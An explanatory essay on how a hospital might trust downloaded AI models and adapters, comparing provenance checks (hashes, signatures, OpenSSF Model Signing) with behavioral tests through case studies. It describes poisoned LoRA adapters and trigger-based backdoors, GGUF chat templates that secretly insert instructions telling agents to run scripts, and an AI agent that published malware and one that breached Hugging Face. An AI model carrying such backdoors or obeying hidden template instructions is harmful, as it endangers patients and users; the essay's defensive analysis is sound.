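# Provenance and Behavior as Grounds for Trusting AI Models, Adapters and Datasets

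## Two grounds for trusting a model

Most organizations that use an AI model did not train it. A company, a university or a hobbyist trains a model and posts the files on a public hub, usually Hugging Face, and other people download, modify and use them. Anyone who downloads a model has two possible grounds for trusting it. One is provenance, the record of who produced the files, from what inputs and by what process, and who has handled them since. The other is behavior, meaning what the model does when somebody tests it.

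Suppose a hospital wants software to read radiology reports and flag neck fractures. It can't send patient records to an outside company, so it plans to download an open model and run it on its own server. It also plans to add an adapter, a small file that a stranger trained to make that model better at radiology. Should the hospital go ahead?

Neither half of the plan is unusual. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lausanne University Hospital, whose rules forbid outside services for patient data, downloaded six open models from Hugging Face and ran them on a server with three graphics cards. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* mentions Japanese hospitals that run models on internal servers to help with documentation. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes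 adapters that its researchers trained themselves for exactly this job. A hospital short of staff and hardware is more likely to download a ready-made adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) puts the number of community adapters on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands and notes that users often deploy them after no more than a quick sanity check.

### What the hospital downloads

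A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its weights. Training starts from a dataset, a collection of examples, and adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model's outputs fit those examples. A checkpoint is a file of the weights saved at some point during training. The models in Lausanne had between 8 and 24 billion weights each.

An adapter changes the behavior of such a model without replacing it. In the common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the trainer leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA, where BA is multiplied by a scaling factor. The neck-fracture adapters had rank 8, so B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter needs only 64,000, so the file is small. *The Grand Software Supply Chain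 of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that an adapter needs the exact base checkpoint it was trained on, yet no tool enforces the match.

An adapter is a small file, but it can make a model much more harmful. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, trained LoRA adapters for Meta's open model Llama-3.3 70B on real patient notes. Some adapters learned from ordinary answers and others from deliberately harmful ones, a technique known as poisoning. With a clean adapter, the model recommended a dangerous drug combination for 5.5% of the notes. With a poisoned adapter, that share rose to 94.5%, and the share of notes for which the model recommended vaccination fell from 100% to 13%.

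That adapter misbehaved with nearly everybody, so a tester who asked about drugs would soon have noticed. A backdoor, which is behavior that somebody plants in a model, is harder to notice because it appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular word, phrase, date or context. In medicine, the trigger could be a billing code, a symptom phrase or a patient's demographic group, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious.

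Three cryptographic tools help establish where a file came from. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a key or identity vouched for a given hash. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, a signature provides evidence of origin, evidence that nobody altered the data, and protection against the signer later denying the signature. An attestation attaches a signed claim to the file, such as how its makers produced it, what tests they ran, or what program is running on a machine. SLSA's *Software attestations*, from a framework for securing the software supply chain, treats attestation as a generalization of plain signing, which covers only the file itself.

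It matters who makes the claim. NIST distinguishes attestation by the producer, by the purchaser and by an independent third party. A hospital that reads "passed our safety tests" on an adapter's page has only the producer's attestation, even if the claim is signed.

### Four questions

With these terms in hand, the hospital's decision breaks up into four questions:

1. Is this the file that the publisher released?
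2. Who is the publisher?
3. How did the publisher make it?
4. What does it do?

Comparing hashes shows whether the hospital has the right file, provided it got the correct hash from a source the attacker doesn't control. It has to check both the base model and the adapter. The same method works for datasets, and NIST recommends that publishers post hashes so that downloaders can tell whether someone has swapped the content since. A fixed file is also useful because hosted models can change. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that on one benchmark the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers who reached it over the internet had no older version to go back to. A hospital with a local copy and a recorded hash can at least confirm that the weights it runs today are the ones it tested last month.

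A signature can tie the file to a publisher, and the OpenSSF Model Signing standard applies this idea to models. How much this helps depends on what the hospital knows about the publisher, because a valid signature shows only who the file came from.

Evidence of how the publisher made the file comes from records. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) describes model provenance as the history of how people built, trained and modified a model, including its datasets, settings and computing environment. An attestation can make such a record hard to alter. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) sketch a coalition of hospitals that pool patient records inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which program ran. The hospitals get a diagnostic model with an attestation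 of who contributed data and how the training went.

But an intact record can still mislead. Allen and colleagues give the example of cameras that sign their pictures. If someone photographs an AI-generated image displayed on a good monitor, the camera will attach a valid credential to the result. In the hospitals' case, the attestation would establish that certain records went into the training, but not whether a participant had doctored them beforehand.

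Finding out what a model does requires testing it, preferably on the hospital's own work. Lausanne's trial shows why this matters even when nobody is attacking anything. Its six models included Phi4, a general-purpose model, and Meditron3-Phi4, a version of it tuned for medicine. When they translated discharge letters from French to English, an automated comparison of meaning ranked Phi4 first and Meditron3-Phi4 last, although a buyer going by their histories would pick the medical model. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of the medical model's translations, but the trial used only 20 letters, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. Results also varied a great deal by task. Llama3.1 was almost perfect at finding a planted sentence in a long letter, but none of the six scored above 0.34 (out of 1) at spotting the names, dates and other details that identify a patient. An older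 and much smaller model, trained only for that task, scored 0.94.

Provenance covers which file it is, who published it and how it was made, while behavior is what the model does. An authentic file with an accurately recorded history can perform badly, as in Lausanne, and a file that performs well in every test may still contain a backdoor.

### Why weights are not like source code

Hospitals already run a great deal of software that other people wrote, and security professionals have decades of practice in deciding when to trust it. Much of that practice relies on source code that other programmers can read and on "reproducible builds", which let anyone turn the same source into the finished program and get the same file, bit for bit. If a supplier's build machine has added malicious code to the program, an independent rebuild produces a different hash, which reveals the tampering.

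Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained artifacts, such as checkpoints and adapters. An expert can work out what a script will do by reading it, but nobody can do the same with eight billion learned numbers, because a single weight has no meaning that a reader could check and a behavior may depend on a great many weights at once. NIST likewise warns that users may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source code. There is also no simple way to repair weights once something has gone wrong. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that weights, unlike a system's stored memory, cannot be checked entry by entry or rolled back to a clean state.

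Rebuilding a model can't confirm how it was made, because two runs of the same procedure, on the same data and machines, end in different weights. Computers round off when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. These tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. Suppose an intruder in a training cluster plants a backdoor and the company unknowingly signs the result. A suspicious customer with the full recipe and enough computing power could repeat the training and get a different hash, but would learn nothing from it, because the hashes would differ even if nobody had tampered with the original run. The publisher's record is therefore the only account of how the checkpoint was made.

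This contrast is easy to overstate, because readable code often goes unread. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for running AI systems and found that the projects and their dependencies came to about 392 million lines of code. No hospital is going to read all of that. The hospital is protected because somebody could read it, and because a flaw, once found, can be traced to specific lines and fixed.

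Several software practices also carry over well to models. Hashes and signatures work on a file of weights just as they do on any other file. Some steps around training, such as preparing the data or converting a file from one format to another, give the same output every time, so an outsider can repeat them and compare the results. A model file may also contain ordinary malware. In February 2024 researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face would run malicious code on the machine of anyone who loaded them. Scanning for malicious code is the right response to that problem, but it won't catch an adapter that gives dangerous advice if its file contains only valid numbers.

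### What a passed check is worth

So the hospital has a handful of checks available, each of which catches some problems and misses others. Probability theory supplies a rule for how much a passed check should reassure:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass if harmful) / P(pass if safe)

The prior odds are the odds that the artifact is harmful before the check, and the posterior odds are the odds after it has passed. The fraction determines how much passing changes the odds. It is the rate at which harmful artifacts pass divided by the rate at which safe ones do.

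If 1% of adapters like the hospital's are harmful (an invented figure, as nobody knows the real one), the prior odds of harm are 1 to 99. If all safe adapters and 10% of harmful ones pass a check, the fraction is 0.1, so passing lowers the odds to 1 to 990, a risk of about 0.1%. Out of 10,000 adapters, for example, 100 would be harmful, and 10 of those would be among the 9,910 that pass. If every harmful adapter passes as well, the fraction is 1 and the risk is still 1%, so any confidence the check adds is false assurance, however expensive the check was or official the certificate looks.

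A check that works very well against one danger can be useless against another. Suppose that 50 of the 100 harmful adapters are files that someone swapped in after release, and the other 50 came from poisoned training. Comparing hashes removes all of the swapped files but none of the poisoned ones, which leaves 50 harmful adapters in 9,950, or about 0.5%. Repeating the comparison will not reduce the hospital's risk any further.

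The same calculation applies to behavioral tests, and the experiment by Yang and colleagues provides real numbers for it. Their poisoned Llama adapter gave an answer without a dangerous drug combination for 5.5% of patient notes, while the clean one did so for 94.5%. If this were the only kind of harmful adapter, a single acceptable answer to a well-chosen question about one patient's drugs would multiply the odds that an adapter is harmful by 0.055/0.945, or about 0.06. That would cut a 1% risk to about 0.06%, a larger reduction than the hypothetical check above would give.

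A general medical exam would do much less. Yang and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where poisoning had raised the rate of dangerous combinations from 0.5% to 60%. The poisoned model scored 80.2% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and the clean one scored 80.8%, a gap well within the margin of error. On another benchmark, PubMedQA, the poisoned model scored 61%, more than six points below the clean one. But a hospital would have no clean copy to compare it with, and that score alone would not look like an attack. For a hospital that sets a pass mark, the fraction is close to 1.

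Even the well-chosen question won't reveal a backdoor if the test doesn't include the trigger. Without the trigger, the adapter answers like a clean one, so the fraction returns to 1 and the hospital learns nothing about the danger it was worried about. Researchers have built models whose backdoors survive safety training.

The hospital can sometimes combine weak checks into a strong one. Two checks that each let through 10% of harmful adapters will together let through 1%, if a harmful adapter that passes one is no more likely than any other to pass the second. Two sets of exam questions don't meet that condition when the trigger is missing from both. A hash comparison and a drug test come closer to meeting it because they fail for different reasons.

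How low the risk must be depends on what the adapter is allowed to do. If a radiologist reads every report anyway, a missed fracture does less harm than in a system that discharges patients unaided. NIST accordingly advises designers to treat models as untrusted components and limit the harm that a bad output can cause. We can rarely put exact percentages on the fractions, but we can usually say whether one is near 0 or near 1, and against which danger. The ten cases that follow range from a counterfeit download page to a mathematical proof. Each requires this judgment about what a check of provenance and a test of behavior would each have shown.

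## A fake OpenAI repository and the reuse of abandoned model names

In early May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter (a repository is a folder that holds a model's files and their change history) reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It looked like the official page for Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI publishes as openai/privacy-filter. Windows users who followed the fake page's instructions installed a program that stole their passwords.

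The security company HiddenLayer identified the malware on May 7. According to its *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including its link to a genuine OpenAI document. Their main change was to tell users to run loader.py, a file they had added. It produced fake training output to look like ordinary model code, then fetched a command from a public website and ran it out of sight. The name of the function that fetched the command suggested that it verified the download's integrity. On Windows the result was a program that collected browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, while on Linux and macOS the command failed silently.

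HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. Since April, another account had hosted a nearly identical loader in six repositories whose names borrowed from well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Downloads and likes

By the time it disappeared, the fake repository had gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, because all but ten of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns. Of these, 504 used a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 used an adjective, a noun and four digits.

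The downloads are harder to judge, but they would have been easy to fake. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, even when the file isn't transferred, and Hugging Face doesn't remove repeat requests by the same user. A total of 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is about four requests a second, which a single computer could make, and the true number of victims is unknown.

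If attackers can fake popularity, harmful repositories will look popular about as often as safe ones, so the fraction from the previous section is close to 1 and a high download count gives a hospital little reason to trust a repository. For a day-old repository from an unknown account, the fraction could even be greater than 1, making the count a reason for suspicion, because very few honest newcomers attract 244,000 downloads in a day. Years of steady use by known institutions are harder to fake and suggest that nothing has gone conspicuously wrong so far, but they don't establish who controls the page today.

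### Names that change hands

A careful reader might have noticed that Open-OSS is not OpenAI, but even exactly the right name is weaker evidence than it seems. Programs fetch models from Hugging Face by a two-part name, Author/ModelName. Only one author can hold a given name at a time, and it goes to whoever registers it first. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, told a mailing list of the free operating system Debian that somebody already held the name "debian". Hugging Face lets an organization link its account to its web domain, and Kastner concluded that this account had no link to debian.org.

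Account names can also pass from one owner to another. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that when an author deleted their account, Hugging Face made the name available again. Whoever registered it could recreate a model at its old address, and every program that loaded the model by name would download the new owner's files.

They illustrate the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model for finding cavities ends up in many clinics' diagnostic tools. If DentalAI deletes its account, the tools can no longer fetch the model, and the failure alerts somebody. The danger is greater if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account before the old one is deleted. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nothing breaks and nobody has a reason to update their code.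 If a stranger registers the old account's name after it is deleted, the redirect stops working and requests go to the stranger's model instead, with no interruption for the clinics to notice.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Customers of both could deploy Hugging Face models from a catalog that still listed models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to them, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model. Google's was an isolated container with limited reach, but at Microsoft they also obtained the permissions of the deployed service, which would have given an attacker initial access to the customer's cloud account. The researchers then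 removed their code. They found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could claim, but they did not report any criminal use of the method.

Google's catalog displayed a green check mark beside some models to show that Google had verified they could run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily have thought it confirmed who made the model. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose author accounts had been deleted. It now labels these models "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This closes most of the gap, although someone might still claim a deleted name and exploit it before the next scan. Saraf and Balassiano describe no comparable fix at Microsoft.

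Hugging Face has given no public sign of changing the underlying rule. Its *Repository Settings* explains who may transfer a model to whom, but not what happens to an abandoned name. The June 2026 entries in its *Changelog* (2026) include a safer way for publishers to upload models from automated systems, but nothing about names. In *How to change your username*, a forum thread from July 2026, a user looked for the policy on old organization names and found none. Users should probably assume that anyone can still claim a deleted name.

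The code-hosting site GitHub has stricter rules. According to *Deleting an organization account*, GitHub holds a deleted organization's name for 90 days. It also permanently retires the full address of any public repository that people copied more than 100 times in the week before the deletion. A similar rule at Hugging Face would protect the models that attackers most want to impersonate.

### Models that turned malicious after release

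On November 26, 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for hidden malware. The resulting report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the website of the security project Malspark, identified five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The title is an overstatement because, as Düzgün acknowledges in the text, the number of downloads is not the number of people affected.

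All five models were in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a short program that turns the conversation into the text the model receives. The attacks used these templates to add instructions that never appeared in the chat window, and did not depend on the weights.

Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k, which uploaded them on November 22 and 24. Each file contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It was hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running these models doesn't read. At first, the templates were clean and the models behaved normally. On November 26, Mir2k replaced the templates with ones that instructed the models to begin every answer with a command. Copying that command into a Windows command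 line unpacked and started the trojan, but loading the model alone did no harm.

The other three came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents with permission to run commands. Whenever the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attacker could use such a common phrase as the trigger because the user would never see the inserted text, so NIST's advice that a trigger must be rare in normal use evidently doesn't apply here.

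The scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. The hospital can't use that rate as the prior odds that a model is harmful, because it is only a minimum for one kind of attack. The scan looked for doctored templates and hidden data, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. It also covered only what was online that day. Two days earlier, the security company JFrog had caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords, one of them under the name of Meta's Llama. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), so they were gone before the scan began.

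### What would have stopped each attack

| Attack | Verified publisher | Pinned revision or hash | File scan | Behavioral test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Yes | No | Possibly, since the loader was readable code | No, running the loader was the danger |
| Reclaimed model name | Yes, if it covers the current owner | Yes | Possibly | Only if repeated on the new files |
| Mir2k | No | Yes, if pinned before November 26 | Yes, with a specialized scanner | Only from November 26 |
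| timdedid | No | No | Yes, with a specialized scanner | Perhaps, if the test includes an agent's tools |

Checking the publisher would have been the easiest defense against the fake Privacy Filter. Anyone who followed a link from OpenAI's website would not have reached the fake page. It is harder to catch an abandoned name that someone else has taken over, because the name is still correct. To detect the change of owner, the user needs evidence tied to the original publisher, such as a linked web domain or a signature.

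Neither would have helped against Mir2k, which wasn't impersonating anyone. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German analysis, notes that the pages for all five models advertised "uncensored" or similarly altered versions, which often don't come from the original developer. Users had to trust whoever altered the models. The Mir2k account was new and had also created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. That history was grounds for suspicion, but verifying the account's identity would not have revealed the trojan. The hospital is in a similar position with its radiology adapter.

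Every change to a repository creates a new revision, identified by a hash. A program that loads a model by name alone normally gets the latest revision, but if it pins a revision, it gets that one or an error. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning because a stranger who reclaims a name can't supply different contents under the old revision's identifier. They also recommend keeping a copy in storage that the user controls, in case the original disappears.

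However, pinning only protects against changes made after the first download. Someone who pinned a Mir2k model on November 24 would have kept the clean template, and the trojan would have sat on their disk with nothing to start it. Someone who first downloaded the model on November 27 and pinned it would have locked in the malicious version, and later hash checks would have correctly shown that the file had not changed. Pinning also could not fix the behavior of the fake Privacy Filter, because its loader fetched commands from another website, which let the attackers change what it did without altering the repository.

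The hospital should also rely on its own record of the hash, because an intruder might replace a file and its displayed hash together. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that the agent ran on its technology. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with public models.

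Hashes also help identify files already known to be malicious. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick then checked Ollama, another site that distributes models, and found a model whose hash matched that of one of the malicious files. It was still available and had 173 downloads.

File scanning had mixed results. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that the site scans every file at each change, but KIberblick reports that the scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models has nine billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. Whatever the reason, antivirus programs raised no alert on the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün's scanner caught the files because it compared each file's length with where the weights should end and examined the templates.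 Templates are readable code, so a reviewer who opens one can see an instruction to download and run a script.

Behavioral testing would have been useless against the fake Privacy Filter, because running the loader to test the model installed the malware. A cautious tester on a Linux server would have seen nothing wrong, and the Windows malware checked for signs that it was on a researcher's virtual machine. The Mir2k models would have passed any test of their answers before November 26, so the fraction was 1, but almost any question could have exposed them afterward. A test of the timdedid models would very likely have included the words "What is", but a tester who hadn't connected any tools for running commands might not have noticed anything odd.

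A hospital may test a model thoroughly in January and still run an untested one in March, if its software fetches the model again by name and someone else has since reclaimed that name. The hospital can prevent this by pinning the revision that passed its tests.

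## OpenSSF Model Signing and what a valid signature proves

Pinning can't show that the hospital's first download was the right one. To check that, the hospital needs the correct hash from the publisher, and a digital signature is a safe way to deliver it. Anyone who knows which signer to expect can check the signature, whether the files came from Hugging Face, a mirror site or a colleague's USB stick.

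OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard for signing AI models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

### How to sign and verify a model

A model usually arrives as a folder. Besides the weights, which may fill dozens of files, the folder holds configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers all of these at once. The publisher's software creates it in four steps:

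1. Hash every file in the folder.
2. List the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest.
4. Publish the signed manifest as a separate file beside the model.

If publishers sign each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files that were never released together. For example, the attacker could pair this month's weights with last year's configuration file, and both signatures would be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single manifest for this kind of reason.

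To verify the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest, then checks the manifest's signature and whether the signer is the one the user expected. Altering a file changes its hash, and editing the manifest to match invalidates the signature. But an attacker can write a new manifest and sign it with their own key. That signature is valid, so only the comparison of signers exposes the swap. OpenSSF's verification tool therefore requires the user to specify the signer they expect or a certificate they trust.

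Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed model signing on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing and signing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a 30-gigabyte folder, took 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent hashing. Checking the signature added about six milliseconds to the time a user spends recomputing the hashes.

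### Signing without a long-lived key

Publishers traditionally sign with a private key that they guard for years. NVIDIA signs its models with a private key and publishes a certificate that others can use to check the signatures. Anyone who steals such a key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name, possibly for a long time before anyone notices.

Users also need a trustworthy copy of the certificate. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to download it from the same online catalog that supplies the models and signatures. An intruder who took over the catalog could replace all three. Verification would then succeed for users who downloaded everything again, but fail for those who used a certificate saved before the intrusion.

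Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, offers a "keyless" alternative, which uses a key for only a few minutes. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming who logged in. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. The software signs the manifest with the private key and submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log, and the publisher no longer needs the private key.

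The certificate expires long before most people download the model. They can still verify the signature, because the proof from the log lets them confirm that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

The log also helps a publisher detect misuse of its name, provided someone at the company monitors it. If a rogue employee signs an unauthorized model as the company, the entry is public. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this as a main reason for having the log. With keyless signing, the publisher has to protect a login instead of a key, since a thief who takes over the publisher's account can obtain a genuine certificate.

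### The case for signing models and datasets

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model hubs are repeating the history of other parts of the internet. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, which issued security certificates for websites, and browsers later began relying on public logs of such certificates. The 2020 attack on the software supplier SolarWinds led to the creation of Sigstore. Model hubs have comparable weaknesses. For instance, researchers had found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, and some accounts there can change hundreds of models. Signatures would let users detect a model that an intruder, or the hub itself, had altered.

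They consider two objections. The first is that AI tools are changing too quickly to settle on a solution now. They answer that hubs can add signing without waiting for the tools to settle, since the method works with any file format. The second is that any workable solution would take too many resources, which their measurements rule out for all but the largest models.

It is harder to say how urgent signing is compared with other defenses. Signing could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, but not the Mir2k models, because their publisher could have signed them.

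A signature also doesn't show what went into a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature "tells the user no information about what a model actually does". They propose that publishers also commit to their training data, in a form that lets them answer questions about it later without revealing the rest of the data.

Suppose the hospital wants to test the radiology adapter on a public collection of reports. If the adapter's trainer used those same reports, a high score could reflect memorization. The proposal would let the trainer prove that a given report was not in the training set:

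1. The trainer uses a secret key to compute a position for each training example. The same example always gets the same position, and the trainer can prove that a position is correct without disclosing the key.
2. At each position, the trainer stores a hash of the example mixed with a random number, so that nobody can guess the example from the hash.
3. The trainer combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up a tree until a single hash remains. The trainer publishes this final hash, which would change if anyone altered, added or removed an example.
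4. When the hospital asks about a report, the trainer proves where that report would be and reveals just enough of the tree to show that the position is empty.

In tests, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took a few tens of microseconds. That is fast enough for real use, but each proof covers only one exact version of an example. A copy of the report with one comma moved has a different hash, so a trainer who used that copy could truthfully deny using the original. The hospital also can't ask about poisoned examples it has never seen.

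The larger problem is that a dishonest trainer could commit to one dataset and train on another. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the remedy, some form of evidence about the training run itself, to future work.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its NGC catalog in March 2025. Version 1.0 of the signing software followed on April 4 (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and OpenSSF published OMS as a formal specification in June. By July, Google's model hub Kaggle had tried a version that automatically signs models when people upload them, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). In September, the Coalition for Secure AI approved its guidance, which recommends OMS and advises publishers to sign models as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and release.

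NVIDIA's catalog also shows how easily a signature can be misread. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* displays a "Signed" badge on the catalog page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it proves that NVIDIA published this copy. A user who wants to know whether the weights match Meta's release has to trust NVIDIA or compare the files with Meta's.

No one seems to have published a count of how many public models carry an OMS signature, or of how many users verify one. The nearest figure is for an older Hugging Face feature that lets publishers sign their changes with long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, which found that fewer than 2% of models used it. PyPI, the main repository for Python software, dropped a similar option in 2023 because few publishers used it and many of the signatures were impossible to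 verify. Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires signatures on every package.

Because few models are signed, a missing signature is very weak evidence of harm. If 98% of safe models and all harmful models were unsigned, finding no signature would multiply the odds that a model is harmful by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. An attacker who can't forge a signature can therefore leave it out. But when a model is supposed to come from a publisher that signs everything, such as NVIDIA, a missing signature is a good reason to stop before using it.

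Software rarely checks model signatures by default, even when they exist. NVIDIA's package for running models compares checksums automatically, but users who want to verify the signature have to run several commands separately. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of servers. Administrators can have the cluster check signatures on ordinary software before it starts, but KServe usually downloads the model after those checks have finished. Red Hat ships an add-on that verifies OMS signatures, but administrators have to label each deployment they want it to cover.

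Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's downloader. Hashing the model while it downloads would add less than 0.1% to the delivery time, but hashing it in a separate pass afterward could add up to 53%. Checking by default could therefore add very little time, but the proposal was still under review as of July 2026.

### A valid signature from a stranger

Suppose the hospital finds a neck-fracture adapter with an OMS signature. The adapter's page lists the signer as a Gmail address that nobody at the hospital recognizes. An engineer downloads the files and runs the verification tool with that address as the expected signer and Google as the identity provider, and verification succeeds.

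The hospital now knows that someone with access to that Gmail account signed exactly these bytes. But the engineer took the expected signer from a page that the stranger wrote, so the comparison of signers was almost certain to succeed. The stranger might be a careful radiologist or the person behind Mir2k. Either could open an email account and sign an adapter in minutes, so harmful adapters pass this check as easily as safe ones. Passing it therefore doesn't change the risk that the adapter is harmful.

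A valid signature would mean more if the hospital had obtained the address elsewhere, such as from a journal article by a research group that had tested the adapter on patients' scans. The signature would then connect the download to that group and its results. The cryptography would be the same, but the hospital would have a reason to trust the signer.

A stranger's signature can still be useful later. When version 2 of the adapter comes out, the hospital can check whether the same account signed it. If someone discovers malware in another model by that signer, the hospital can connect it to its own adapter. The Coalition for Secure AI bases its guidance on this idea. Publishers make signed claims, and users stop trusting anyone they catch making a false one. That deters a company with a reputation to lose, but an attacker can abandon one Gmail account and open another.

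### A trusted publisher with an intruder

Knowing who the publisher is doesn't help if someone else has gained control of the publisher's release process. LiteLLM is a popular open-source program that lets developers call models from many providers in the same way. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI under the project's real name. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that the code stole cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that ran it.

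LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build pipeline, which automatically tests and packages each release. An advisory posted to the oss-sec mailing list (2026) explains that a compromise of Trivy had exposed an access token, which the attackers used to publish their versions. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image used pinned versions of its components.

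Whether a signature would have stopped the attack depends on how the project signed its releases. If a maintainer had signed each release from a separate machine, the stolen token would have let the attackers upload files but not sign them, and users who verified signatures would have rejected the new versions. If the build pipeline had signed releases automatically, an intruder with enough control over the pipeline could have obtained a valid signature.

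Sigstore recommends that training pipelines sign the models they produce. Kaggle's prototype makes signing even easier by signing each upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. This protects the files after upload, but an attacker who can upload as the publisher could probably get a valid signature too. The features that make signing easy enough for everyone to use also make it depend more on the systems an attacker is likely to break into.

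In either case, a Sigstore signature would have left a public log entry that might have alerted the maintainers, but they would have had to react within minutes to protect most of the people who downloaded the malicious versions. Testing the new version on a machine that held real credentials could also have exposed them, even if the models behind it answered well.

During the cleanup, LiteLLM's team checked the previous 20 versions by hand and found no sign of compromise, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the work, according to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026). The project then published hashes of the audited releases so that users could confirm their copy was clean.

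### Files outside the signature

A signature covers only the files in its manifest. Many organizations sign the weights and the main software packages but leave out the smaller text files that determine how a model is used, such as prompt templates and settings. The malicious timdedid templates were inside the same GGUF files as the weights, so signing those files would have covered both. In other formats the template may be a separate file, and if the manifest omits it, someone can replace it without invalidating the signature.

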